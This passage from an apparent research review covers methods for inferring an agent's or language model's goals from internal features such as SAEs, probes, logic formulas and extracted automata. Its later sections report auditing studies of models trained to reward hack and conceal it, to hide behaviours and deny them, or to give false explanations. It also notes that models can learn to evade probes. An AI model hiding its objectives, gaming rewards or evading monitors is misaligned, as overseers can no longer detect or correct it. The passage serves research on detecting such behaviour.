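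An investigator can avoid much of this problem by choosing the feature before she intervenes. A direction from an SAE, or from a probe trained only to read the property, is not selected for its effect on behaviour. If she instead trains a map to make the swaps succeed, she should repeat the whole procedure on a network with random parameters. SAEs need the same control because they can find plausible features in random transformers.

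### Running the interventions

Let the unit vector d be the feature's direction, and let s = h·d be the feature's strength in the activation h. The four tests below use the goal "reach the coin, then come back to the start" and a feature that is strong once the agent has touched the coin. Let s₀ be the feature's typical strength before the agent touches the coin.

| Test | New activation | What the agent should do if it uses the feature |
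|---|---|---|
| Ablate | h − (s − s₀)d | After touching the coin, fail to head back |
| Amplify | h + cd, for some c > 0 | Head back without having touched the coin |
| Swap between inputs A and B | h_A + (s_B − s_A)d | Behave in A as if it were at the stage reached in B |
| Random direction | h plus a change of the same size in a random direction | Carry on much as before |

For example, if h = (3, 4), d = (1, 0) and s₀ = 0.5, then s = 3. Ablation gives (0.5, 4), and amplification with c = 2 gives (5, 4). Swapping in a strength of 1 from another input gives (1, 4).

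Ablation is a sensible first test, and it shows whether the behaviour depends on the feature. Amplification tests whether the feature is enough to produce the behaviour, but a large c can create activations that never occur naturally and make the agent behave oddly for unrelated reasons. This is less of a risk with a swap, which uses a strength that the network itself produced. The random comparison shows how often an arbitrary disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. In each test, the investigator should write down the predicted action in advance, because an intervention can also change behaviour just by impairing the agent, for example by making it stumble into walls.

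*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes two requirements for interventions that remove information: they should be complete, removing everything about the property, and selective, leaving unrelated information intact. The investigator can check completeness by training a new probe after the ablation and testing if it can still detect that the agent has touched the coin. She can check selectivity by testing whether her probes for the walls and the agent's position still work.

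If editing a feature doesn't change the agent's behavior, the agent may not use the feature, but there are other possible explanations. The network may have other copies of the information, as the maze network did, with 11 cheese channels and other routes the researchers did not find. In the GPT-OSS-20B study, replacing activations changed the model's actions only when the researchers did it at all layers. The edit may also be too weak, or come after the network has already used the feature. Or it may work in only one direction, as in the experiments by Mini and colleagues, where subtracting the cheese vector had a strong effect but adding it had none.

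If the maze has only one open path, the agent will take it whatever the agent's features represent, so the investigator needs situations where the edit should change the best move. She can also compare the effect of the edit with the effect of moving the real coin. If moving the coin doesn't change the agent's behaviour, she can't expect an edit to the coin feature to do more. If moving the coin has a large effect and the edit has none, she should try other layers and edit several features together before she drops the predicate.

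She also needs enough trials. If an edit changes nothing in 30 mazes, it could still have an effect in up to about 10% of mazes. She could easily miss a feature that matters only in rare situations, so it is better to search for those situations than to repeat the test in ordinary mazes.

Training a model against a probe can make the probe unreliable, because the model may learn to avoid the probe's direction without changing the behaviour the probe was meant to detect.

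## Building and scoring goal hypotheses from internal predicates

Once the investigator has internal predicates that recur across dictionaries and affect what the agent does, she can use them to state goal hypotheses. She still has to combine them into formulas and decide which formula best explains the agent's behaviour. Many formulas will fit the recordings equally well, so she needs a rule that weighs fit against complexity.

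### The scoring rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a goal hypothesis φ after seeing the agent's behaviour:

P(φ | behaviour) ∝ P(φ) × P(behaviour | φ)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A simplicity prior sets P(φ) to 2^(−L(φ)), where L(φ) is the number of bits it takes to write the formula down, so each extra bit halves the probability. P(behaviour | φ), the likelihood, is the probability that an agent with this goal would behave as recorded. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

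cost(φ) = L(φ) − log₂ P(behaviour | φ)

The best hypothesis has the lowest cost. One that costs ten bits more than its rival is about a thousand times less probable.

The likelihood depends on an assumption about how well the agent pursues its goal. For episodes with two possible outcomes, a simple assumption is that 90% of the time the agent brings about the outcome that satisfies the formula. To apply this to an internal formula, the investigator must first find out which outcome satisfies it. She can prepare two recordings, one ending in each outcome, run the network on both, and check where the formula is true. If her predicates are noisy, she can use label probabilities instead of definite labels.

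She needs both recordings because a formula can be true of everything the agent does without giving any information about its goal. In a maze without lava, "always not lava" is true whether the agent goes to the coin or to the wall. Because it doesn't favour either outcome, its likelihood is only 0.5 per episode.

### Listing the candidates

A computer can search for the best formula by listing formulas in order of size. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Roy, Pote and colleagues, 2025) does this for linear temporal logic. A formula's size is its number of operators and predicates, with a negated predicate counted as one, so "eventually (coffee and eventually office)" has size 5. The algorithm starts from the predicates and their negations and builds larger formulas by adding operators to smaller ones. It discards redundant formulas, such as "eventually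 eventually coin", and those that nest too many temporal operators.

The number of formulas grows quickly with the number of predicates. With three operators that take one formula (next, eventually, always) and three that take two (and, or, until), the counts before removing redundant formulas are:

| Size | Example | With 8 predicates | With 131,072 predicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | coin | 16 | 262,144 |
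| 2 | eventually coin | 48 | 786,432 |
| 3 | (not lava) until coin | 912 | about 206 billion |

Each predicate added to a formula multiplies the number of possible formulas by roughly the size of the dictionary. An investigator can list all the short formulas over a few dozen predicates, but with a full SAE dictionary she can list only those that contain a single feature.

Roy and colleagues look for the smallest formula that holds for a set of desirable policies and fails for a set of undesirable ones. Their formulas can include probabilities, which suits agents that sometimes fail. For example, one formula requires the agent to get coffee and then reach the office with a probability of at least 0.9, and to avoid the decorations with a probability of at least 0.9. But someone studying a single trained agent has no undesirable policies to compare it with, and the smallest formula that holds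 for one agent is usually trivial. In place of undesirable policies, the scoring rule uses outcomes that the agent could have brought about but didn't.

### What an internal predicate costs

In the training mazes, "eventually coin" and "eventually wall" predict the same outcomes and are equally long, so they get the same score. In mazes with the coin away from the wall, the agent's behavior counts against "eventually coin". Suppose the investigator then makes the wall permeable, and the agent passes through it and keeps going, as in CoinRun. None of her eight external predicates describes this, but her SAE has a feature, *blocked*, that is active when the agent cannot go further right. In ordinary mazes this happens at the wall, but a permeable wall does not block the agent, so "eventually blocked" predicts that the agent will go through it.

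Both formulas contain "eventually", so their lengths differ only in the number of bits needed to name the predicate. Naming one of 8 external predicates takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and naming one of 131,072 features takes log₂ 131,072 = 17 bits, so the internal hypothesis starts 14 bits behind. The internal hypothesis gives a probability of 0.9 to the agent going through the wall, and the external one gives it 0.1. Each episode in which the agent goes through the wall therefore favours the internal hypothesis by log₂(0.9/0.1) = 3.17 bits.

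| Episodes that only the internal hypothesis predicts | Bits gained | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16,384 to 1 for *wall* |
| 4 | 12.7 | 2.5 to 1 for *wall* |
| 5 | 15.8 | 3.6 to 1 for *blocked* |
| 6 | 19.0 | 32 to 1 for *blocked* |

So it takes five such episodes to make up for the extra 14 bits. If the external hypothesis made no prediction instead of a wrong one, each episode would provide only log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits, and it would take 17 episodes. The episodes also have to be reasonably independent. Five runs in the same maze provide little more evidence than one if the agent always takes the same route there.

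The 17-bit penalty on internal predicates protects against coincidences. Suppose every feature in the dictionary were unrelated to the agent's goal, and each had an even chance of matching the agent's choice in any episode. After ten episodes, an investigator who searched the dictionary would still find about 131,072 / 2¹⁰ = 128 features that had matched every choice by luck.

The researcher needs fewer bits to name a feature if she first shortens the list of candidates. If 64 features remain after she has checked which ones recur and which ones affect behaviour, naming one takes 6 bits, and a single episode makes up the difference from the external predicate. But she has to shorten the list without using the episodes she will score. Otherwise she has already searched the whole dictionary for a match and should count the full 17 bits.

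The 3 bits for an external predicate can be misleading for a similar reason. If the investigator thinks of "cannot go any further right" only after watching the agent go through the wall, she has chosen it from everything she could have said about the maze. Counting it as just a ninth predicate on her list assigns it far too few bits.

### When one concept takes three features

Feature splitting makes internal hypotheses longer. If an agent goes to anything yellow, but the dictionary splits yellow into gems, lines and coins as before, naming the three features takes 3 × 17 = 51 bits. Joining them takes two uses of "or", and in a grammar with eight symbols each "or" adds 3 bits, for a total of 57. The internal hypothesis now needs 18 episodes instead of five to make up the difference with an external predicate *yellow* that takes 3 bits.

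Most of the extra bits come from splitting one feature into three, which adds 40 bits. Enlarging the dictionary from 16,384 features to 131,072 adds only 3 bits for each feature named.

Splitting can also make the best-scoring formula wrong. Including the feature for yellow lines adds 20 bits, 17 for the feature and 3 for the "or", which is justified only if the feature predicts at least seven episodes that no other feature predicts. If yellow lines appear in only four episodes, the best-scoring formula leaves them out and describes an agent that wants yellow gems and coins but not yellow lines, even though the agent went to the line in all four.

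To avoid this, the investigator can group the split features into a single predicate before scoring. If the group matches a broad feature from a smaller dictionary, she can name that feature instead. This takes 14 bits for a dictionary of 16,384 features, plus one bit to identify which of the two dictionaries it comes from.

### Extracting machines from hidden states

Some researchers extract an automaton from a trained network's memory instead of building formulas from predicates. Most of this work uses recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. If the hidden states fall into a few groups, and the network behaves alike for all the states in a group, each group can become one state of a finite automaton.

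Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, did this for networks that accept or reject strings of symbols. They used L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton by asking two kinds of question:

- **Does the network accept this string?** Running the network gives the answer.
- **Is this automaton equivalent to the network?** If not, L* needs a string on which they disagree.

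The second question is too hard to answer exactly, so the method compares the proposed automaton with a rough map of the network's hidden states. The map begins with all hidden states in one group. When the map and the automaton give different results for a string, the network's output on that string shows which is wrong. If the automaton is wrong, the string becomes a counterexample for L*. If the map is wrong, the method splits a group in two.

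For seven standard test languages, the method recovered the right automaton in under two seconds each. It also recovered 36 of 54 randomly generated languages exactly, with a limit of 30 seconds per network. It did badly on networks that had learned something complicated. One network classified simple email addresses perfectly on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples, but the method soon found that it accepted "25.net". After nearly three minutes, L* proposed an automaton with 134 states that was hardly better than guessing on the training set. The extraction describes what a network learned rather than what its developers intended, and an investigator wants the same from a goal hypothesis. But the researchers supplied the symbols, which were letters and digits, so only the states came from inside the network.

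Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, took both the states and the symbols from the network. For each Atari-playing agent, they trained two small autoencoders, one for its hidden states and one for the features it computes from the screen. Every number in an autoencoder's code had to be −1, 0 or 1. They inserted the autoencoders into the agent, let it play, and recorded which codes followed which. This gave them a Moore machine, an automaton in which each state has an action attached. They then merged equivalent states and symbols.

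For Pong, this reduced 373 states and 372 symbols to 3 states and 10 symbols, and the machine still matched the agent's perfect score of 21. Each symbol led to the same action whatever the state, so the agent did not need memory. The machine for Bowling had only one symbol, so it played a fixed sequence whatever was on the screen. The machines did less well in other games. In Breakout, the best machine scored 423, compared with 773 for the agent, because the autoencoders reproduced rare moments poorly. After clearing the first board, the machine did not press the button that continues the game.

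In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found that the smallest machine was often hard to understand, because merging states put very different game situations together. They started from the full machine instead and looked at the points where the next state depended on the screen. In all seven Atari games they studied, they could remove every branch but one at each of these points without lowering the score. One machine for Space Invaders had 102 such points, and none were necessary. The games always unfolded the same way, so a fixed sequence of moves was enough. An investigator who watched such an agent shoot at approaching aliens might conclude that it wants to hit them, but the recordings would not distinguish this from repeating a memorised sequence.

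These machines describe policies rather than goals. A Moore machine for the maze agent might show that it goes left after symbol 4. This predicts the agent's moves as long as the same symbols and transitions recur, but it does not explain their purpose. A goal hypothesis is a claim about where the agent is trying to end up, so it can predict a new route when the layout changes. The investigator could still use the extracted symbols and states as internal predicates and score formulas built from them. She would have to work out what the symbols and states mean, which Koul and colleagues left for future work.

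*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method, MIPS, that turns neural networks into Python programs. MIPS trains the smallest recurrent network it can find that performs a task perfectly. It then checks whether the hidden states form clusters that could represent bits, or a regular grid that could represent whole numbers. If so, it writes the network's computations as a lookup table and searches for the shortest formula that reproduces it.

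For adding two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, enough for two bits. There are 4! = 24 ways to assign the four values of two bits to four clusters, and MIPS tries them all and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. With c and d as the next digits of the two numbers, the result was equivalent to:

```
output = carry XOR c XOR d
carry  = 1 if carry + c + d > 1, else 0
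```

Both lines use the old value of *carry*. This is the usual method of adding by hand, though nobody specified in advance that one of the bits would be a carry. The simplicity rule selected both the program and the meaning of the clusters. However, the number of assignments grows from 24 for two bits to 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo could not solve from examples. The largest network had a hidden state of only 81 numbers. MIPS failed when noise put a few wrong entries in the lookup table, or when the network stored information as continuous quantities. Michaud and colleagues left transformers for future work. A transformer can use information from earlier positions instead of carrying everything in one hidden state, so these methods do not directly apply to current language models.

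### Using features to suggest hypotheses

With large language models, researchers have used SAE features more loosely, as a source of hypotheses that people can read. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, introduced a method called HypotheSAEs. Given a set of texts and something to predict about them, such as which of two headlines got more clicks, it works in three steps:

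1. Convert each text into a list of 1,536 numbers with an embedding model, and train an SAE on these lists.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the target from the features, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero.
3. Ask a language model to describe each remaining feature, and keep the description that best predicts when the feature is active.

One resulting hypothesis was that headlines mentioning surprise or shock get more clicks. On held-out data, 45 of the method's 60 hypotheses about headlines, restaurant reviews and US congressional speeches were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for the alternatives.

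The researchers also worked out how much predictive power can get lost when a description replaces a feature. Let S be the difference in the average target, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts with and without a property. Then:

```
|S(description) − S(feature)| ≤
        1 − min(precision, recall)
  ─────────────────────────────────────────────
  min(P(description false), P(feature false))
```

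Suppose S is 0.30 for a feature, the description matches the feature with a precision and recall of 0.9, and the feature and description are each false for 95% of texts. The two values of S can then differ by at most 0.1/0.95, or about 0.11, so S for the description is at least 0.19. A slightly inaccurate description is therefore acceptable when the feature has a strong effect.

These features belong to the embedding model, which only reads the texts, and not to the people who clicked on the headlines. An investigator who applied HypotheSAEs to a language model's transcripts would learn what distinguishes them, but the predicates would be external because they would not describe the activations of the model that wrote the transcripts.

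In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to study the human preference data that developers use to train models. Across seven datasets, a few understandable features accounted for most of the preference signal that more opaque models could detect. On the LMArena website, where people vote for the better of two responses, users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Movva and colleagues report that relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance. Their method is an easy way to list what training rewarded, which is a starting point for guessing what a model learned to pursue.

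Another group used SAE features to study reinforcement learning in Diplomacy, a strategy game in which players negotiate. They ran Gemma 3 27B, with an SAE of about 262,000 features, over 1,800 transcripts from one successful training run and one failed run. They looked for features that became more or less common during training, and a language model then grouped related features into broader hypotheses. One hypothesis was that the agent, which played France, increasingly spoke like Napoleon. Another was that it sent more duplicate messages as training went on, which text searches confirmed. This makes sense because the agent earned a reward of 0.2 for each message. But it also wrote more duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing.

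The duplicates show how a rewarded behaviour can suggest several goals. "Send messages" fits the reward but does not predict the repeated diary entries. "Repeat text" accounts for both, and so does a habit, unrelated to any goal, that the agent picked up from sending messages.

The researchers tested the hypotheses by asking language models to distinguish early-training passages from later ones, with and without a hypothesis as a hint. The hint helped significantly for 90% of the grouped hypotheses, 45% of those from single features and 21% of those a language model wrote after summarising the transcripts. In a study with 25 people, however, some of the SAE hypotheses and most of the summary-based ones made the answers worse. Adding the ten best features to an untrained agent's instructions raised its average score by about 14%. This shows that the hypotheses contained useful information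 about how to play well, but not that the trained agent was pursuing what they describe. As with HypotheSAEs, the activations came from a model that processed the transcripts afterwards.

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that SAEs are more useful for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. This supports the earlier suggestion to find a concept with an SAE and then train a probe for it.

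### Features that predict reward

Developers often train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train a language model to earn high scores from it. The features behind these scores are natural candidates for goal predicates. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built reward models from Llama-3 models in which the score is a weighted sum of SAE features:

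r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i, wᵢ is its learned weight, and M is the number of features. Readers can see which features raised or lowered a score, and changing a weight changes what the model rewards. One feature with a positive weight seemed to concern calculations and programming, and another seemed to concern ethical considerations. *SparseRM* (2025) predicts preferences from a few SAE features of Gemma-2-9b-it. On a truthfulness test, four of its ten most prominent features concerned whether statements were correct.

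But a reward model is a separate network from the language model that learns from it, and the language model may learn something different. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) trained small language models with feedback, for example to write positive film reviews, and fitted SAEs to the layers that had changed most. They used probes on the SAE features to estimate how positively the model rated a text, and compared this estimate with the feedback the text would have received. A gap between the two would suggest that the model had learned something other than what the feedback rewarded.

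Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, also probed the model that produces the behaviour. They trained their probe to predict, before the model starts to answer, whether its answer will be correct. The probe could do this using fewer than 1% of the coordinates of a layer's activation, which they call "value neurons". In a version of Qwen-2.5-7B, setting the top 1% to zero in a single layer reduced accuracy on maths problems from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37%, depending on the layer, while setting random coordinates to zero had almost no effect. Removing the value neurons changed accuracy on two tests of factual recall by less than four percentage points, so the damage was not completely general.

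Xu and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary, partly because the selected coordinates may overlap with ones that simply have very large activations. Even if the coordinates do estimate the chance of success, that would not show what the model's goal is. A model could use the estimate to decide how long to think about a problem, which would affect performance whatever the model was trying to achieve.

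### When good reasoning turns out to be a finished answer

A feature that predicts reward may track something that merely accompanies good performance. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. They took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward pieces of reasoning from reinforcement learning, trained a 16,384-feature SAE on the activations these texts produced in Llama-3.1-8B, and looked for features that separated the two groups.

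The silhouette score measures how well the two groups of texts separate. It runs from −1 to 1 and is high when each text is much closer to its own group than to the other. With all the features, the score was only 0.005. It was 0.79 on a map made from selected features, but those features were chosen because they separated the groups.

The researchers then checked what the selected features might indicate. A simple classifier that used only words and short phrases separated high-reward from low-reward texts with an AUROC of 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out texts. Three facts about a text's form (its length, whether the reasoning section was properly closed, and whether the final answer was in a box) were enough for 0.70, though this figure varied a lot between splits of the data. A boxed answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward texts and 69% of the low-reward ones. The features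 that seemed to indicate good reasoning largely indicated that the solution was complete.

An SAE trained by other researchers on ordinary text did not separate the groups, with a silhouette score of 0.012. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that their own SAE had mostly fitted the form of its training texts. They did not train an SAE on an unfiltered sample of similar texts, so they cannot tell whether the result came from selecting texts by reward or would occur with any SAE trained on this kind of text.

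Zhang and colleagues' reward model may have a similar problem. Two of the three passages they quote to illustrate its calculations feature end in a boxed answer.

A simplicity prior is not enough to prevent this mistake. Given the percentages above, knowing whether a text has a boxed answer provides about 0.15 bits of information about which group it belongs to, or roughly 295 bits over the 2,000 texts. Naming one of 16,384 features takes only 14 bits. A feature that only detects boxes would therefore beat random guessing by a wide margin, and an investigator who had labelled it "good reasoning" would think she had strong evidence. More texts of the same kind would increase the margin.

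She should instead compare the feature with the external hypothesis "the answer is in a box", which is simpler to state and explains much of the same data. She can also select features after controlling for the suspected confound. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts HypotheSAEs to do this, so that the regression looks for features that predict the target after controlling for chosen properties such as length. But if almost all the high-reward texts have a boxed answer, there will be few unboxed ones to compare, and she will have to write examples herself, including sound solutions that stop just before the final answer and bad ones that end in a box.

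## Testing the best hypothesis in new situations and on models with known goals

So far, the best-scoring formula has only explained behaviour the investigator has already seen. To test it, she needs new situations where it and its closest rivals predict different choices, and she has to check that her predicates still work in them. She can also try the whole method on models with known goals to see how often it gives the right answer.

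### Finding situations where the hypotheses disagree

Random new mazes make a weak test, because rival hypotheses often agree about them. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, describe a more systematic approach. They designed it for people who know how a system should behave but cannot write this down in temporal logic. The person only has to say whether a given trace is acceptable, and the algorithm does the rest:

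1. List every formula up to a certain size that fits the traces labelled so far, and take one of the smallest as the current hypothesis.
2. Pick a rival from the list and search for a trace that satisfies one of the two formulas but not the other.
3. If no such trace exists, the formulas are equivalent, so discard the rival.
4. Otherwise, ask the person to label the trace and remove every formula that the label contradicts. If this removes the hypothesis, the rival takes its place.
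5. Repeat until no rivals are left.

In one example, a robot picks up objects and delivers them. The current hypothesis is that a delivery follows every pickup, and a rival adds that there is no other pickup in between. The trace {pickup}, {pickup}, {deliver} satisfies the current hypothesis but not the rival. The user rejects this trace, so the rival becomes the new hypothesis.

The algorithm identified all 36 target formulas with a simulated user, in some cases from over five million candidates. It needed an initial sample of about ten traces, plus an average of 6.2 additional labels when it could use any trace, or 2.5 when it could use only traces possible in a particular environment.

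Random testing did much worse. A faster version of the algorithm, which compared the hypothesis with only three rivals per round, returned the wrong formula in 135 runs in these environments. Testing each wrong formula on 60 random traces exposed only three of them, and testing on 300 exposed 21. The formulas that passed disagreed with the target on at most 0.2% of random traces, so a formula can match the target on almost all traces and still describe the wrong goal.

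An agent cannot label traces, but the investigator can use its choices instead. She builds a maze where one route satisfies the hypothesis and another satisfies the rival, and sees which one the agent takes. The routes should be about equally easy, and the episode should end when the agent reaches either destination, because otherwise it could visit both the coin and the wall and satisfy both formulas. Choices are noisier than labels, so she should update the formulas' scores over several mazes rather than discard a formula after one run.

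For the coin-and-wall agent, no training maze can provide such a test. Roy and Huang met the same limit in a taxi simulation, where no possible trace separates "eventually deliver the passenger" from "eventually pick up the passenger and then deliver them", because a delivery requires a pickup. To separate the coin from the wall, the investigator has to change the environment:

| Maze | Eventually coin | Eventually wall | Eventually blocked |
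|---|---|---|---|
| Training maze | goes right | goes right | goes right |
| Coin on the left, solid wall | goes left | goes right | goes right |
| Coin on the left, permeable wall | goes left | goes right, with no reason to pass through the wall | goes right and through the wall |

The last maze distinguishes all three hypotheses, so she should start with it. The episode must continue after the agent touches the wall so she can see whether it goes through. Choosing traces that split the remaining formulas evenly also helped Roy and Huang. With this change, their faster version succeeded in 64 of 80 runs in the environments, up from about 40.

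If the agent does something that no formula predicted, she has to go back and look for new features.

### When a prediction fails

Roy and Huang assume that it is always certain which predicates are true. This is risky for internal predicates, because in unusual situations, which are often the most useful for testing, a feature may stop tracking what it tracked before.

Suppose feature 17 has tracked the coin in every maze so far. The investigator predicts that the agent will go to the coin in a new set of dark mazes, but it goes to a torch. Perhaps it never wanted the coin. But if feature 17 responds to torches in the dark, the hypothesis "eventually feature 17" correctly described what the agent would do, and her only mistake was translating the feature as "touching the coin".

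Suppose she was 80% confident in the goal hypothesis and, independently, 70% confident that the feature would still track the coin in the dark. If she is right about both, the prediction comes true 90% of the time, and otherwise 30% of the time. If the prediction fails once and she hasn't checked the feature, her confidence in the goal hypothesis should fall only to 62%. If she has confirmed that the feature still tracks the coin, it should fall to 36%. If she has found that it doesn't, the failure isn't evidence about the goal, so her confidence should stay at 80%.

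She can find out by checking the feature and the behaviour separately:

1. Fix the threshold and write down the predicted choice in advance.
2. Place the agent at chosen squares in the new mazes, such as on the coin, beside it and at the torch. Record when the predicate is true, and count the misses and false alarms.
3. Let the agent move freely, and use only external predicates to record where it goes.

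| Feature in the new mazes | Agent's choice | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Still tracks the coin | Goes to the coin | Supports the goal hypothesis |
| Still tracks the coin | Goes elsewhere | Counts against the goal hypothesis |
| No longer tracks the coin | Goes to the coin | Supports the external version of the hypothesis, but the predicate needs repair |
| No longer tracks the coin | Goes elsewhere | Leaves the goal open until she has a working predicate |

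In the last two cases, she can train a new probe for the coin on the recordings from step 2. If the probe works, the network still represents the coin, but in a different way. She can then use the probe as the new predicate and intervene on its direction to test whether the agent uses it. If no probe works, the agent may not recognise coins in the dark, so she cannot use these mazes to tell whether it wants them.

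An investigator who repairs the predicate after every failure can rescue almost any hypothesis, so after each repair she needs to make a new prediction about mazes she has not used. If every new type of maze requires another repair, she should drop the hypothesis.

This procedure is based on reasoning, not on an experiment that tested all of it. Ahmed and colleagues came closest to step 2 in their robot study, where they named features only after checking that they remained precise in new episodes.

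### Agents trained on two goals in sequence

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides a large set of agents on which an investigator could practise. Each agent learned to reach an object in an 8×8 maze, such as a red cross. Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible objects. Brown and Young trained one agent on each object, then trained copies of each agent on a second object, for a total of 108 agents. Agents trained with irrelevant objects in the maze brought the total to 298.

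They then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and included a colour and two shapes that had never been goals. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. When the researchers gave each object a single score for each agent, the scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of held-out pairs.

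After training on a second goal object, the agents still valued features of the first. If the two objects shared a feature, such as being red, that feature became more valuable to the agents, and the new feature gained less value than it otherwise would have.

Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the value of the goal object to a fixed level. Take a simplified version where all features are equally easy to learn and the fixed level is 2:

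| Training so far | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

After the first stage, a red ring is already worth 1 because it is red. The second stage has to add only 1 more, half to red and half to ring. The ring feature ends at 0.5, but it would have reached 1 if the agent had trained only on the red ring. The red cross is now worth 2.5 and the red ring 2, so this simplified agent still prefers its old goal.

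The full model also lets some features be easier to learn than others, and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. It describes all 298 agents with 57 fitted parameters. When the researchers fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to explain only a small part of the differences between agents.

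An investigator studying such an agent should therefore include its earlier training goals among the candidate hypotheses. She may also need a scoring program rather than a formula to express that the agent likes red rings but prefers red crosses.

Brown and Young did not examine the networks' activations, but they released their code and data, so others can. An investigator could extract features from these agents, use them to build scoring programs, and predict choices between pairs she had not yet looked at. The new colour and shapes would also test whether her features keep their meaning. The main limitation is that the "true" goal is unknown, even though the training history and the choices are known. The agents also share one network design, with one training run per sequence of goals. Finally, reaching an object has no stages that would test the temporal part of a goal grammar.

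### Language models with planted objectives

Researchers can train an objective into a language model and ask someone else to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model the objective of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in unintended ways, and trained it to conceal this. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. Four teams are too few to measure how much each tool helped, and a team cannot repeat the exercise once it knows the answer.

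Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI investigator. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as defending Russia's geopolitical interests or trying to make users emotionally attached. Some versions learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. All of them also learned not to confess to it. The investigator had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

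With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The most effective added tool had another model write many openings for the target model to continue as plain text, and it raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that used activations helped or hurt depending on how the researchers had trained the target models. For models trained on documents, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the researchers had used the weaker of two methods for preventing confessions, but lowered it by about 3.5 percentage points when they had used the stronger one. SAEs gave little benefit for any type of model.

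SAE features did help in one case, by leading the investigator to ask about AI policy. It recognised a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts with the features, compared with 1 of 16 with chat alone, but two prompting tools succeeded in 15 of 16. In another case, the features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, a good clue that the model was writing code to pass specific tests, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed it. A more systematic way of turning features into hypotheses might have helped. However, many of the planted behaviours, such as flattery, are closer to habits than to goals.

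Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested whether internal tools add anything when a model's own explanations are missing or false. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules about one to four of ten listed facts. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some learned to give a false explanation and some learned no explanation. An AI investigator saw ten decisions, sometimes with additional information, and had to predict others:

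| Additional information | No explanation learned | True explanation learned | False explanation learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

Relevance patching estimates how much each fact influenced the decision. Its scores clearly separated the facts that mattered from those that did not, while scores from SAE features did no better than chance. This supports choosing features by their effect on the decision rather than by what they represent. However, both studies used SAEs that other researchers had trained on the original models, so these SAEs may have lacked features for what the new training added.

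Results on planted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary use. In one, a model misjudged the range of numbers that a function called with (10, 2) could return, apparently because the function's inputs were named "max" and "min". The model made this error in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one of 30 when the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b". The researchers gave an AI predictor transcripts of such behaviours and asked whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. SAEs and two tools that describe activations in words did not improve its predictions.

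Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours stand out because they activate concepts that have no source in the prompt. The causes of natural behaviours are usually in the prompt already, so the predictor needs to find the connection between cause and behaviour. One tool's output made such a connection explicit for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. But the study did not let the predictor intervene on activations, because this could have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict, so the result doesn't rule out methods that include interventions.

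Tests on planted behaviours can also make tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that many altered models had lost general abilities. When they retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with a gentler method, one internal tool recovered the hidden rules better in the models whose abilities had improved most. This was a correlation, but it is a good reason to check that a test model still works normally before drawing conclusions about the tools.

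### Changing beliefs instead of mazes

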